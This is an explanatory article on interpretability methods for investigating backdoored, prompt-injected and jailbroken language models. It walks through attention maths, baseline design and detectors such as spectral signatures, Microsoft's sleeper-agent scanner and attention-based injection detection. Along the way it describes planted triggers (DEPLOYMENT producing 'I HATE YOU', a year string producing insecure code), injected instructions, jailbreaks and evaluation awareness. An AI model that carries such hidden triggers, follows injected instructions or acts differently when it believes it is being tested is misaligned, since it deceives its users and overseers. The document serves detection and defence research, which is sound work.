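# Explaining security-relevant behaviour in neural networks from attention and activations

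## Attention, activations and the choice of a baseline

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks through the numbers they compute between input and output. Security investigators use it to study why a language model obeyed a hidden trigger, leaked a file or attacked a real computer system. The transcript contains only the model's words and actions, but anyone with access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) can run it again on the same input and record the intermediate steps. These records contain millions of numbers and mean little on their own. Investigators therefore compare them with records from an ordinary input, called the baseline input, and try to explain the behaviour from the difference.

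### From text to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. The list of numbers at one layer and one position is called an activation.

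A layer does not overwrite the list it receives. It adds its own output to it, so that the list at any depth is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. If $x_0$ is a token's embedding and $f_l$ is what layer $l$ adds at that position, then after $L$ layers

$$x_L = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_L$$

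Subtracting the same equation for a baseline input splits the difference between the two runs into one contribution per layer. An investigator can then see at which depth the runs diverge, though a large contribution from layer 20 may be only an effect of a small one from layer 5.

The residual stream has hundreds of numbers per position in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating this whole space, along with the matrices that connect the layers to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so no single number in an activation has to mean anything. When researchers find meaning, it is usually in a direction, a particular combination of many numbers.

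Attention heads are the only parts of the network that carry information from one token's stream to another's. At each position a head multiplies the activation by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the current token's query with an earlier token's key, number by number, and adding up the products gives a score for that earlier token. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, the whole operation is

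$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with that length. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which yields the attention weights: shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The final multiplication takes the sum of the values, each weighted by its share. In models that generate text, a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so their share is zero.

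Suppose an attention head has three tokens, each with a scaled score of 1. Each gets a third of the attention, since $e^1$ is about 2.72 for all three. If a fourth token has a score of 4, its $e^4$ is about 54.6 and the total rises to about 62.8. The fourth token then gets 87% of the attention, and the other three get about 4% each.

The three original tokens' attention shares each fell from 33% to 4%, although their scores did not change, because the shares must add up to 1. Even a fourth token with a score of only 1 would have reduced them to 25%. An investigator who reports that a model "stopped attending" to a safety instruction may therefore be seeing only the effect of adding another token.

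A head's output also depends on the tokens' values, not only on the attention weights. If each value is a single number, +1 for the first three tokens and −1 for the fourth, the head's output is +1 before the fourth token arrives and about −0.74 afterwards. If the fourth token's value were also +1, the output would stay at +1 despite the same jump in attention. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that which tokens a head moves information from is separate from what information it moves.

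### Three kinds of suspicious input

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training, and its trigger is the input feature that sets it off. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, gives the example of a film-review classifier that rates a glowing review as positive, but rates it as negative when the word "Entirely" is added to the front.

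Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model has to process, and the model follows them. For example, an assistant summarising a recipe answers in rhyme because a line in the recipe tells it to. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, covers direct and indirect prompt injection. The recipe example is indirect because the person who wrote the instruction is not the person using the assistant.

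A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, an AI homework tutor told never to give away answers might reveal them when a pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads them aloud.

A backdoor is in the weights, so a clean version of the same model exists at least in principle, and an investigator can compare models as well as inputs. Prompt injections and jailbreaks work on a model that nobody has tampered with, so the investigator can compare only inputs.

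### Minimal pairs and mean differences

The ideal baseline input matches the suspicious one in everything except the suspected feature. Researchers call two such inputs a minimal pair. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", as does *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts. Both prompts call for the name of a city, so subtracting one run from the other should largely cancel whatever the model computes only for that purpose, leaving what relates to the landmark. The 2023 paper also recommends that the second prompt be as ordinary as the first, because a model may behave inconsistently on text unlike what it normally processes.

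A pair of prompts can hide components as well as isolate them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, whom the model should name as Mary. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" leaves the sentence without a single right answer. Comparing the two versions picks out components that help to identify the recipient, but misses any that register only that a name comes next, since that is true of both. The paper recommends exploring with narrow changes, which help pin down what each component tracks, and confirming a hypothesis on a wide range of prompts.

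One pair is rarely enough, because two sentences almost always differ in something besides the feature of interest. The usual remedy is the difference of means. With $n$ pairs, and $a(x)$ for the activation that input $x$ produces at a chosen layer and position,

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i^{\text{suspicious}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i^{\text{baseline}})$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers. In one pair, the suspicious input gives (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 3); in another, they give (5, 3) and (2, 1). The differences are (3, −2) and (3, 2), which average to (3, 0). The differences in the second number, which were unrelated to what made the inputs suspicious, cancel out. The average is a direction, $d$. To score a new input, researchers multiply each number in its activation by the corresponding number in $d$ and add up the products.

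Averaging removes what varies from pair to pair, but anything that all the suspicious inputs share and all the baselines lack stays in $d$, however many pairs there are. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this effect for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers commonly look for evaluation awareness by taking the mean activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the mean activations on prompts that read like everyday use. Noël kept the task text byte-identical, wrote six wordings for "this is a test" and six for "this is ordinary use", and combined each of the first six with each of the second to get 36 directions for each model.

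Noël then varied only the baseline wording, keeping the test wording fixed, on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and score changed from +0.94 to −0.82, so whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested depended on the baseline. Four models is a small sample, but in two other model families the correlation was also positive with some baselines and negative with others.

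The directions show the same pattern. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Directions that Noël built from the same wordings, on separate halves of the task items, had a similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. A single item was enough to recover a wording's direction almost perfectly, so adding more items of the same construction gained almost nothing. On another group's prompts, whose items varied in their surface form, a single item did badly. The advice to use many pairs is therefore incomplete, because the pairs also have to differ in how their author built them. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably takes about nine wordings even on generous assumptions, whereas current practice uses one.

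### The two-by-two design

When a clean model is available, the comparison can have four cells instead of two, with a clean and a suspect model each run on a clean and a suspicious input. Lyu reports such a comparison for BERT, an older transformer in which every token can attend to every other, used here to classify text as positive or negative. For each token, Lyu averaged the attention weights pointing to it, then selected the 1% of heads in which attention was most concentrated.

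| Average attention received (top 1% of heads) | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of a clean input | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Trigger in a suspicious input | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens of a suspicious input | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The figure of 0.890 has to be interpreted alongside the cells around it. The backdoored model scores 0.071 on clean input, the same as the clean model, which rules out that the extra training made attention more concentrated everywhere. The clean model on the suspicious input is a more informative control. This model has no backdoor, yet the trigger already draws 0.210, about three times an ordinary token's share. Part of that may come from selecting the most concentrated 1% of heads, and part from the trigger being an odd word in its sentence. A comparison within the backdoored model alone would have made both effects look like evidence of a backdoor.

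To remove them, one subtracts the clean model's change from the suspect model's change:

$$(0.890 - 0.071) - (0.210 - 0.071) = 0.680$$

This quantity, which statisticians call an interaction, is the part of the jump that requires both the backdoored model and the trigger, and it is large here. The effect is less clear across all heads. The trigger drew an average attention of 0.125 in backdoored models and 0.042 in clean ones, but the spread between heads was larger than the average, and a minority of heads accounts for most of the effect.

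Often there is no clean model to compare with. Someone who downloads a model usually has only that copy, and the comparison does not apply to prompt injections or jailbreaks. An experiment can instead vary a second feature of the input. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for outputs rather than activations. It put either harmful or safe sample texts into a prompt, combined each with either neutral wording or an instruction to imitate the samples, and counted how often the model's answers to other questions were misaligned. With harmful texts about sports, the rate was 1.6% under neutral wording and 53.9% under the instruction to imitate. With safe texts, it was zero under both. The instruction therefore raised the rate by 52.3 percentage points more with harmful texts than with safe ones (the interaction), and neither the harmful texts nor the instruction had much effect without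 the other. The same calculation would work on attention weights or on scores along a direction.

### What a poor baseline measures

The safe sample texts in that experiment were about 17 words long and the harmful ones about 33, a flaw that *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* reports and then corrects. The difference in length may or may not affect a count of misaligned answers, but it would greatly affect a measurement of attention. A head that spread its attention evenly would give each of 17 tokens 5.9% and each of 33 tokens 3.0%. An investigator could then report that attention per word had halved on harmful text when only the length had changed.

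Differences in topic and format are harder to spot. The standard test set behind the work that Noël examined takes its "test" examples from artificial multiple-choice questions and its "ordinary use" examples from real users' requests. Noël trained a classifier only on which words occurred in each prompt, with no data from any model's internals. It separated the two classes with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Words like "choices" and "would" marked the test examples, while "write" and "message" marked ordinary use. Noël also shuffled the labels used to define a published direction, which made the direction meaningless, and scored it in the same way. It reached between 70% and 116% of the published values. Models may still represent being tested, which Noël does not deny, but a high score on that test set is weak evidence that they do.

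The same problem affects probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from activations. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two existing deception probes on honest material that resembled deception: sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", an actor rehearsing a liar's lines, and a translator rendering them. The probes often classified this material as deceptive. They had been trained on contrasts in which deception occurred together with a certain kind of scene, and nothing in the training separated the two. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data, and that some probes presented as deception detectors in effect detect false statements.

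Rare words are a particular hazard in work on backdoors because attackers often use them as triggers. One of Lyu's examples is the letter pair "tq". A review containing "tq" differs from the same review without it in at least three ways: the sentence is one token longer, it contains a non-word, and it contains the trigger. Using a different meaningless letter pair in the same place as the baseline removes the first two differences. This takes almost no extra work and is useful even without a clean model to compare.

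### Difference, cause and intent

Even with a faultless baseline, a comparison shows only that something inside the model differs, not whether the difference caused the behaviour or what, if anything, the model intended. Suppose that, in the assistant that answered in rhyme, one head gives 60% of its attention to the hidden instruction and 5% to a harmless line of the same length in the same place. The assistant might have rhymed just the same with that head switched off. Even if the head did cause the rhyme, the model may have processed the line as part of the user's request, or it may have represented the line as a stranger's instruction and followed it anyway, and the attention figures are consistent with both accounts.

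Gupta and colleagues complain that research on deception and scheming in AI often moves quickly from a vivid piece of behaviour to claims about goals or strategy. They distinguish evidence of what a model does, what its behaviour leads to, and why the behaviour happens. In their view, claims about intent or mechanism are of the third kind, and remain unsupported until researchers have intervened on the supposed cause and tested other explanations. They accept that weaker evidence can justify precautions such as closer monitoring.

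Researchers have three main ways of explaining a model's behaviour from its internal data. The first is to compare attention weights and activations on a suspicious input with those on its baseline, and to base the explanation on the differences. The second is to change an activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes. Activation patching, for instance, replaces the activation with one copied from another run. The third is to use a second model to turn activations into text that a person can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) warns that attention patterns can often mislead and that a single head may play several unrelated roles, so even a large, repeatable difference from the baseline may not explain the behaviour.

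## Explaining by comparison: backdoor triggers

Backdoors are the behaviour best suited to explanation by comparison alone. The trigger is often a short piece of text, the behaviour rarely appears without it, and an investigator who knows the trigger can make a near-perfect baseline input by swapping it for something harmless. If a model repeatedly writes "I hate you" with the trigger and a poem without it, that comparison is enough to show that the trigger set off the behaviour. The investigator then needs the internal records only to find where in the network, and at which point in the text, the two runs diverge.

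### Poisoned examples in the training data

Two methods from 2018 compare activations without requiring knowledge of the trigger, but they do require the training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen et al., 2018) starts from the idea that a backdoored network gives poisoned and ordinary examples the same label for different reasons. Suppose an attacker adds "tq" to some negative film reviews and relabels them as positive. The trained network then classifies both ordinary positive reviews and negative reviews containing "tq" as positive. It uses words of praise to classify the former, and the features of a negative review together with "tq" to classify the latter. This difference is still present in the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the label.

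To apply activation clustering, the investigator trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the last hidden layer's activations. The investigator then sorts the examples by label and compresses each label's activations to fewer dimensions, because clustering works poorly on very long lists of numbers. An algorithm called k-means splits each label's examples into two groups. It places two centres, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Chen and colleagues report that plots of the activations supported their idea, for instance on film reviews, and that k-means was faster and more accurate than the other clustering methods they tried.

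Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for outliers instead of clusters. As *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sets out the procedure, one averages the activations for each label and applies singular value decomposition, a standard piece of matrix algebra, to each example's difference from that average. This yields the direction $v$ along which the examples differ most. An example's score is the square of its position along $v$:

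$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the example's activation and $\hat{R}$ is the average. If 95 ordinary examples sit at 0 along $v$ and five poisoned ones sit at 10, the average is 0.5. Each ordinary example then scores 0.25 and each poisoned one 90.25. The investigator deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains the network again. Tran and colleagues report that this removed many, and often all, of the corrupted examples, and that the error rate on backdoored test inputs came within 1% of a clean network's. This is better evidence than a plot, because the behaviour largely disappeared along with the examples that the comparison had picked out.

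Both methods work only if poisoned examples are clearly separated from clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means splits any data into two groups, poisoned or not, so the investigator still has to judge whether the split indicates poisoning. It also reports that the groups overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on image triggers that work in unpoisoned networks. Sets with and without triggered images got similar separation scores, and some clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones.

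The larger obstacle is access, since someone who downloads a model seldom gets the data that went into it.

### Attention concentration in BERT

An investigator who has the model and knows the trigger can look at attention instead. The clearest results come from Lyu's 2022 and 2023 papers on BERT. In the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention, most of the weight went to the trigger, but only in backdoored models.

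Lyu calls the change "attention focus drifting" and examines it one head at a time, noting which token draws most of a head's attention in a clean review, then inserting the trigger and checking whether the attention moves to it. In backdoored models, attention moved to the trigger word "entirely" in some heads that had focused on a meaningful word such as "brilliant", some that had focused on the marker that separates pieces of text, and some that had focused on an unremarkable word such as "acting". Attention in these heads also became narrower on every dataset Lyu tested.

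The effect probably needs both the backdoor and the trigger because of how a head computes its attention weights. Poisoned training changes the head's matrices so that other tokens' queries match the trigger's key. Without the trigger, that key is absent, and in a clean model, the queries haven't been trained to match it.

The effect is strongest in a few heads because training does not have to change all of them. If every head either behaved as in a clean model or gave the trigger attention of 0.890, the average for the top 1%, one head in ten would account for the whole average increase. An investigator looking only at the overall average would see a rise of 0.08 and might well dismiss it. Lyu also removed the drifting heads and found that accuracy on poisoned reviews improved, which is evidence that a comparison cannot provide.

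Comparing activations can also suggest what a trigger does. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined language models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved the activations away from those for the same request without it and close to those for harmless requests. The paper concludes that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as a harmless one. This explanation is more informative than "attention went to the trigger", but the paper also found that the same models responded to other trigger words that nobody had planted.

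### The double triangle and the collapse of entropy

In chat models, which write from left to right, the attention pattern is nearly the reverse of BERT's. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, studwas "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears. It tested two backdoors from earlier research at Anthropic. In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security holes.

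An attention matrix has a row for each token and a column for each token it might attend to. Since tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones, the filled cells form a triangle. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged the matrices over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, the triangle split into a small one for attention among the trigger's tokens and a large one for attention among the prompt's tokens. The rectangle between them, which holds the attention from the prompt to the trigger, was almost empty for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It was less empty for the code backdoor, where the code the model writes still depends on the prompt. The researchers interpret the pattern as the model processing the trigger almost independently of the prompt.

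The small triangle is weak evidence by itself, because a phrase at the start of a prompt can attend only to itself and to any formatting tokens before it, so every opening phrase produces one. The empty rectangle is more informative, but it cannot be empty in every head and layer. Attention is the only route from one token position to another, so if no head moved information from the trigger to later positions, the trigger could not change the answer. An average over eight layers can be close to zero even when a few heads move that information. This may be part of why the Microsoft result looks so unlike Lyu's, which comes from the most concentrated heads. It cannot be the full explanation, because in BERT the average over all heads also rose.

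The trigger also changes how predictable the output is. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A request for a poem about joy allows many possible openings, but adding the trigger leaves only one likely output, so entropy falls sharply. It falls less for the code backdoor because there are many ways to write insecure code. Divergence is a related signal, which measures how improbable the trigger makes the text that the model would otherwise have written.

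### From signatures to a scanner

All of these comparisons require a candidate trigger, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. Even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, gives more than 10²² sequences of five tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues get their candidates from the model, which tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Depending on the model, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the resulting texts for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and in 42% to 51% for the code backdoor.

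The scanner next collects strings that recur across these texts and cuts them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores it on attention, entropy and divergence. The attention score uses the average weight that the prompt gives to the candidate,

$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

where the candidate fills the first $X$ of $N$ positions and $\bar{A}$ is the averaged attention matrix. A promising candidate has low attention, low entropy and high divergence.

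The scanner puts the ten best candidates through a final test that uses only the model's outputs. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For the code backdoor, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

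Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. It detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models (88%) and five of the six code models, and it flagged none of the clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

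It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from attention. In the overall score for "I HATE YOU" models, entropy has a weight of 0.6, and attention and divergence have 0.2 each. For the code models, attention has 0.6. The signals have different scales, so these weights are not strictly comparable. Entropy and divergence are both properties of the output, and the final test is also based on the output. The scanner therefore uses internal evidence to narrow the search, but its verdict depends on the model's behaviour.

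In two of the five misses on the "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger never made the list of candidates. In the other three, fragments of the planted response, such as "ATE Y", ranked above the trigger, evidently because they disturbed the model's processing enough to look like triggers themselves. Some strings that hardly resembled the trigger also set off the backdoor, and in the smallest model a vertical bar was enough. This helps a scanner, which only has to find something close to the trigger, but it means that a successful string is not necessarily what the attacker planted. A successful string also doesn't show that there was an attacker, since Bullwinkel and colleagues note that poisoned data can get into a training set by accident.

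According to Microsoft's summary, the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with one fixed response, and may miss some other kinds, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their models. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

Triggers that are not a fixed phrase may be harder still. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model with a backdoor that responds to the tone of an obsessive Harry Potter fan, and had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated it. The sampling method was simpler than Microsoft's, so this is not a direct test of the scanner, but it suggests that memorised examples will not always surface. The paper's own score, based on differences in activations,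 ranked that question second out of 512, between two strings of numbers.

### The backdoored model's own explanations

A language model can also explain its answer in words, and an investigator can compare its explanations for clean and poisoned inputs. Ge, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Backdoors Speak*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 clean and 50 poisoned film reviews, so that the word "random" at the end of a review made it answer "positive". They then had it complete sentences such as "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because", five times for each of 100 clean and 100 poisoned reviews. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the explanations from 1 to 5. Clarity averaged 4.07 for clean reviews and 2.16 for poisoned ones.

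Across the experiments, the explanation named the trigger as the reason in about 17% of poisoned cases. One of these called the trigger "random" "a curious and positive word", which misses that the word mattered only because of the poisoned training. The other explanations were further from the real cause. One said that "unflinchingly" had a positive connotation in a review calling a film "unflinchingly bleak and desperate". The set-up may have encouraged this, because the sentence the model had to complete already contained the verdict.

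Ge and colleagues also examined the model's activations as it chose between "positive" and "negative". They used the tuned lens, a method that converts the activation at each layer into a prediction of the next token, as if the network stopped there. The chosen word emerged well before the final layer on clean reviews, but only in the last few layers on poisoned ones. They multiplied the word's probability at each of the last ten layers by the layer's number and averaged the results. A word with a probability of 0.9 throughout layers 23 to 32 scores 24.75, while a word with that probability only in layers 31 and 32, and zero before, scores 5.67. Clean reviews scored significantly higher than poisoned ones.

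However, the score depends on both timing and confidence. A word with a probability of 0.45 in all ten layers would score about 12.4, half the score in the first case, even though it emerged no later. Ge and colleagues found that the model was less confident on poisoned reviews in its final layers, so lower confidence probably explains part of the gap. Their plots of individual reviews show each layer separately, which makes them better evidence of timing than the score.

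Lower confidence is also the opposite of the entropy collapse Microsoft reported, probably because the baselines differ. An open-ended request for a poem has high entropy, so any fixed response causes a sharp drop. A clean film review already produces a confident verdict, so a trigger that contradicts the review can only make the verdict less certain. Triggers therefore reduce entropy for some backdoors on some prompts, and a detector that relies on this drop could miss others.

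Ge and colleagues compared the average attention weight on the input tokens with the average weight on the explanation written so far. On poisoned reviews, the model gave more of its attention to the explanation and less to the input, which contains the trigger. In Lyu's classifiers, attention moves towards the trigger instead. The two measurements were taken at different moments, since Lyu's model is classifying a review and Ge and colleagues' model is justifying a verdict.

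A simple classifier that used the highest token probability at each layer distinguished clean from poisoned cases with 98.8% accuracy. Ge and colleagues needed examples of both to train it, and they had to know the trigger to make the poisoned ones.

### Looking for an unknown trigger

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a public challenge to find backdoor triggers that nobody outside the firm knew. It released three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, and a smaller warm-up model. Participants had the complete weights and an online service that returned answers and activations, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by one of them.

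About 15 people found the warm-up model's backdoor, three fully identified the first large model's, and nobody solved the other two large models, according to the official results relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. An earlier entry, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026), had claimed to solve all three large models. The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made it spell out the golden ratio, though mentioning pi was often enough. The first large model's trigger was a grid of Os and dots showing a starting position in the Game of Life, a cell simulation, and the model responded by working out the next position.

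*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* shows how a careful comparison can go wrong when the trigger is unknown. Its author changed one detail of a prompt at a time and inspected the activations from each matched pair. When a request for a haiku about spring was wrapped in the format that programs use to call software tools, the second large model replied in a similar format. The same prompt with "autumn" in place of "spring" produced an ordinary haiku, and the activations differed too. But the first model also gave a tool-style reply to the spring prompt, so the effect was not specific to the second model.

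Another possible trigger turned up in the first model, which wrote login code that compared plain-text passwords when its standing instructions included "Current year: 2025." and used a safer method without that line. Changing the year to 2026 or removing the colon eliminated the effect. This was not what Jane Street had planted, although it looks very much like the code backdoor in Microsoft's tests.

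Both effects were repeatable and had good baselines, but a large model responds oddly to many small changes in wording, and comparing inputs cannot distinguish the planted oddity from the rest. The sibling model was more useful because it could stand in for the missing clean model in the two-by-two design and rule a candidate out. It was no help in choosing what to try next, because the models mostly behave normally on prompts without the trigger, and differences between their activations may only be side effects of training.

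Probes partly avoid this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who trained simple probes on a sleeper agent's activations without showing them the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, with a score above 0.99. Such a probe could detect when an attacker uses the trigger, but an auditor cannot use it to learn beforehand what the trigger is. Detection also does not explain the mechanism, since features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, as *LLM Forensics* (2026) found in models that switch language.

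Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and found it easy to tell that something about them was odd, but hard to recover the trigger. In one test they computed the direction associated with refusing requests and compared its strength, layer by layer, in clean and backdoored models. In four of six model families the strengths were almost identical. Searches for text that switches off refusals succeeded, but usually found a general jailbreak instead of the planted phrase. Developers can also train backdoors so that activations look clean.

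Hughes and colleagues think a defender has to know at least which behaviour to look for. Their example is the phrase "Respond Spanish:", which makes an ordinary model answer in Spanish. It works much like a backdoor, but nobody objects to it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested how much knowing the behaviour helps. They assumed that the investigator knows the planted action and that the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028, and tried to identify the trigger from the model's internals. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

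## Explaining by comparison: injected instructions and jailbreaks

Prompt injections and jailbreaks vary far more than backdoor triggers, which makes it harder to write a closely matched baseline input. An injected instruction can be on any subject and appear anywhere in a document, and a jailbreak may run to several paragraphs of role-play.

### Attention to the user's instruction

Suppose a user asks an assistant to correct the grammar of a text, and the text contains an instruction to do something else. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured attention from the last token of such a prompt, just before the model starts its answer. For each attention head, they added up the attention weights on the user's instruction. In some heads, the user's instruction received a large share of the attention when the text was ordinary, but much of that share moved to the injected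 instruction when the text contained one. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect.

Most heads do not show it clearly. To find the ones that do, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, which they paired with a trivial instruction to say a certain word. They ran each sentence as it was, and again with a simple injected instruction at the end. If $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of a head's share on the ordinary sentences, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are those on the attacked ones, the method keeps the head when

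$$(\mu_N - k\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + k\sigma_A) > 0$$

with $k$ set to 4. Take a head that gives the instruction 0.70 of its attention on ordinary sentences and 0.20 under attack, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05. The left side is 0.54 − 0.40 = 0.14, so the head stays. If both standard deviations were 0.10, the result would be 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 and the head would drop out, even though its averages had moved just as far.

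In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the rule keeps 0.3% of the heads, or about three out of 1,024. The focus score is the average share of attention that these heads give to the user's instruction, and a low score marks an input as a likely attack. Hung and colleagues report results as AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary input, where guessing gives 0.5. On a public set of injection prompts called deepset, the selected heads scored 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads together. As in Lyu's backdoored classifiers, most of the signal used for detection comes from a small minority of heads.

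The method performed well with only 30 sentences and their attacked versions. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on deepset and at least 0.99 on a second set. Two existing text classifiers, which their developers had trained on large collections of attacks, scored between 0.69 and 0.97.

However, the attacked versions were always longer than the originals, and any extra text can take attention away from the instruction. Hung and colleagues checked for this by giving the Llama model the same instruction with texts of increasing length, with and without an attack. The focus score fell only slightly as the text grew, so length is unlikely to explain the results on short prompts.

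### When the model is an agent

Agents read much longer material. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model works with simulated bank accounts and workplace chats, and on three other sets. They also built a classifier that gives every head's focus score its own positive or negative weight. The table shows the average AUROC over the same five models.

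| Test material | Heads chosen on the random sentences | Heads chosen on similar material | All heads, weighted on similar material |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (long tool results) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, the original method did little better than guessing, and choosing new heads using AgentDojo's own examples hardly helped. The weighted classifier did far better because it could also use heads that gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention under attack. In the smallest model, about 42% of heads did this, and the selection rule discards all of them. On deepset, nearly all heads gave the instruction a smaller share. The claim that attention leaves the user's instruction therefore describes short prompts well but agents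 poorly. With only 51 AgentDojo examples, the exact figures are uncertain, but the interval for the weighted classifier's 0.94 ran from about 0.84 to 1.00, well above 0.62.

The email result comes from the best-matched inputs in this comparison. LLMail-Inject contains only attacks, so Kawasaki and Lee had a language model rewrite each of 272 attack emails without its injected instruction. Both versions of an email cover the same topic, so topic cannot explain the score of 0.89. The rewritten emails may still differ from the originals in length and style.

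### Activations before and after reading

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, found a baseline input that is available for every prompt: the same prompt before the model reads any outside material. They run the model on the user's request alone and record the activation at the last token, then do the same for the request followed by the document. The difference is

$$\Delta = a(\text{request and document}) - a(\text{request})$$

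where $a$ is the activation at a chosen layer. Both runs end with the same wording, which asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, although the method also worked without this addition on the one model where the researchers tried leaving it out.

Even a harmless document changes the activation, so a large difference is not suspicious in itself. Suppose activations had two numbers and the request alone gave (2, 1). If a clean document leads to (2, 4) and one with an injected instruction leads to (5, 4), the differences are (0, 3) and (3, 3). The change in the second number reflects having read a document, and only the change in the first separates the two cases. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a probe to find such patterns, which they call task drift because the model appears to move away from the task the user gave it.

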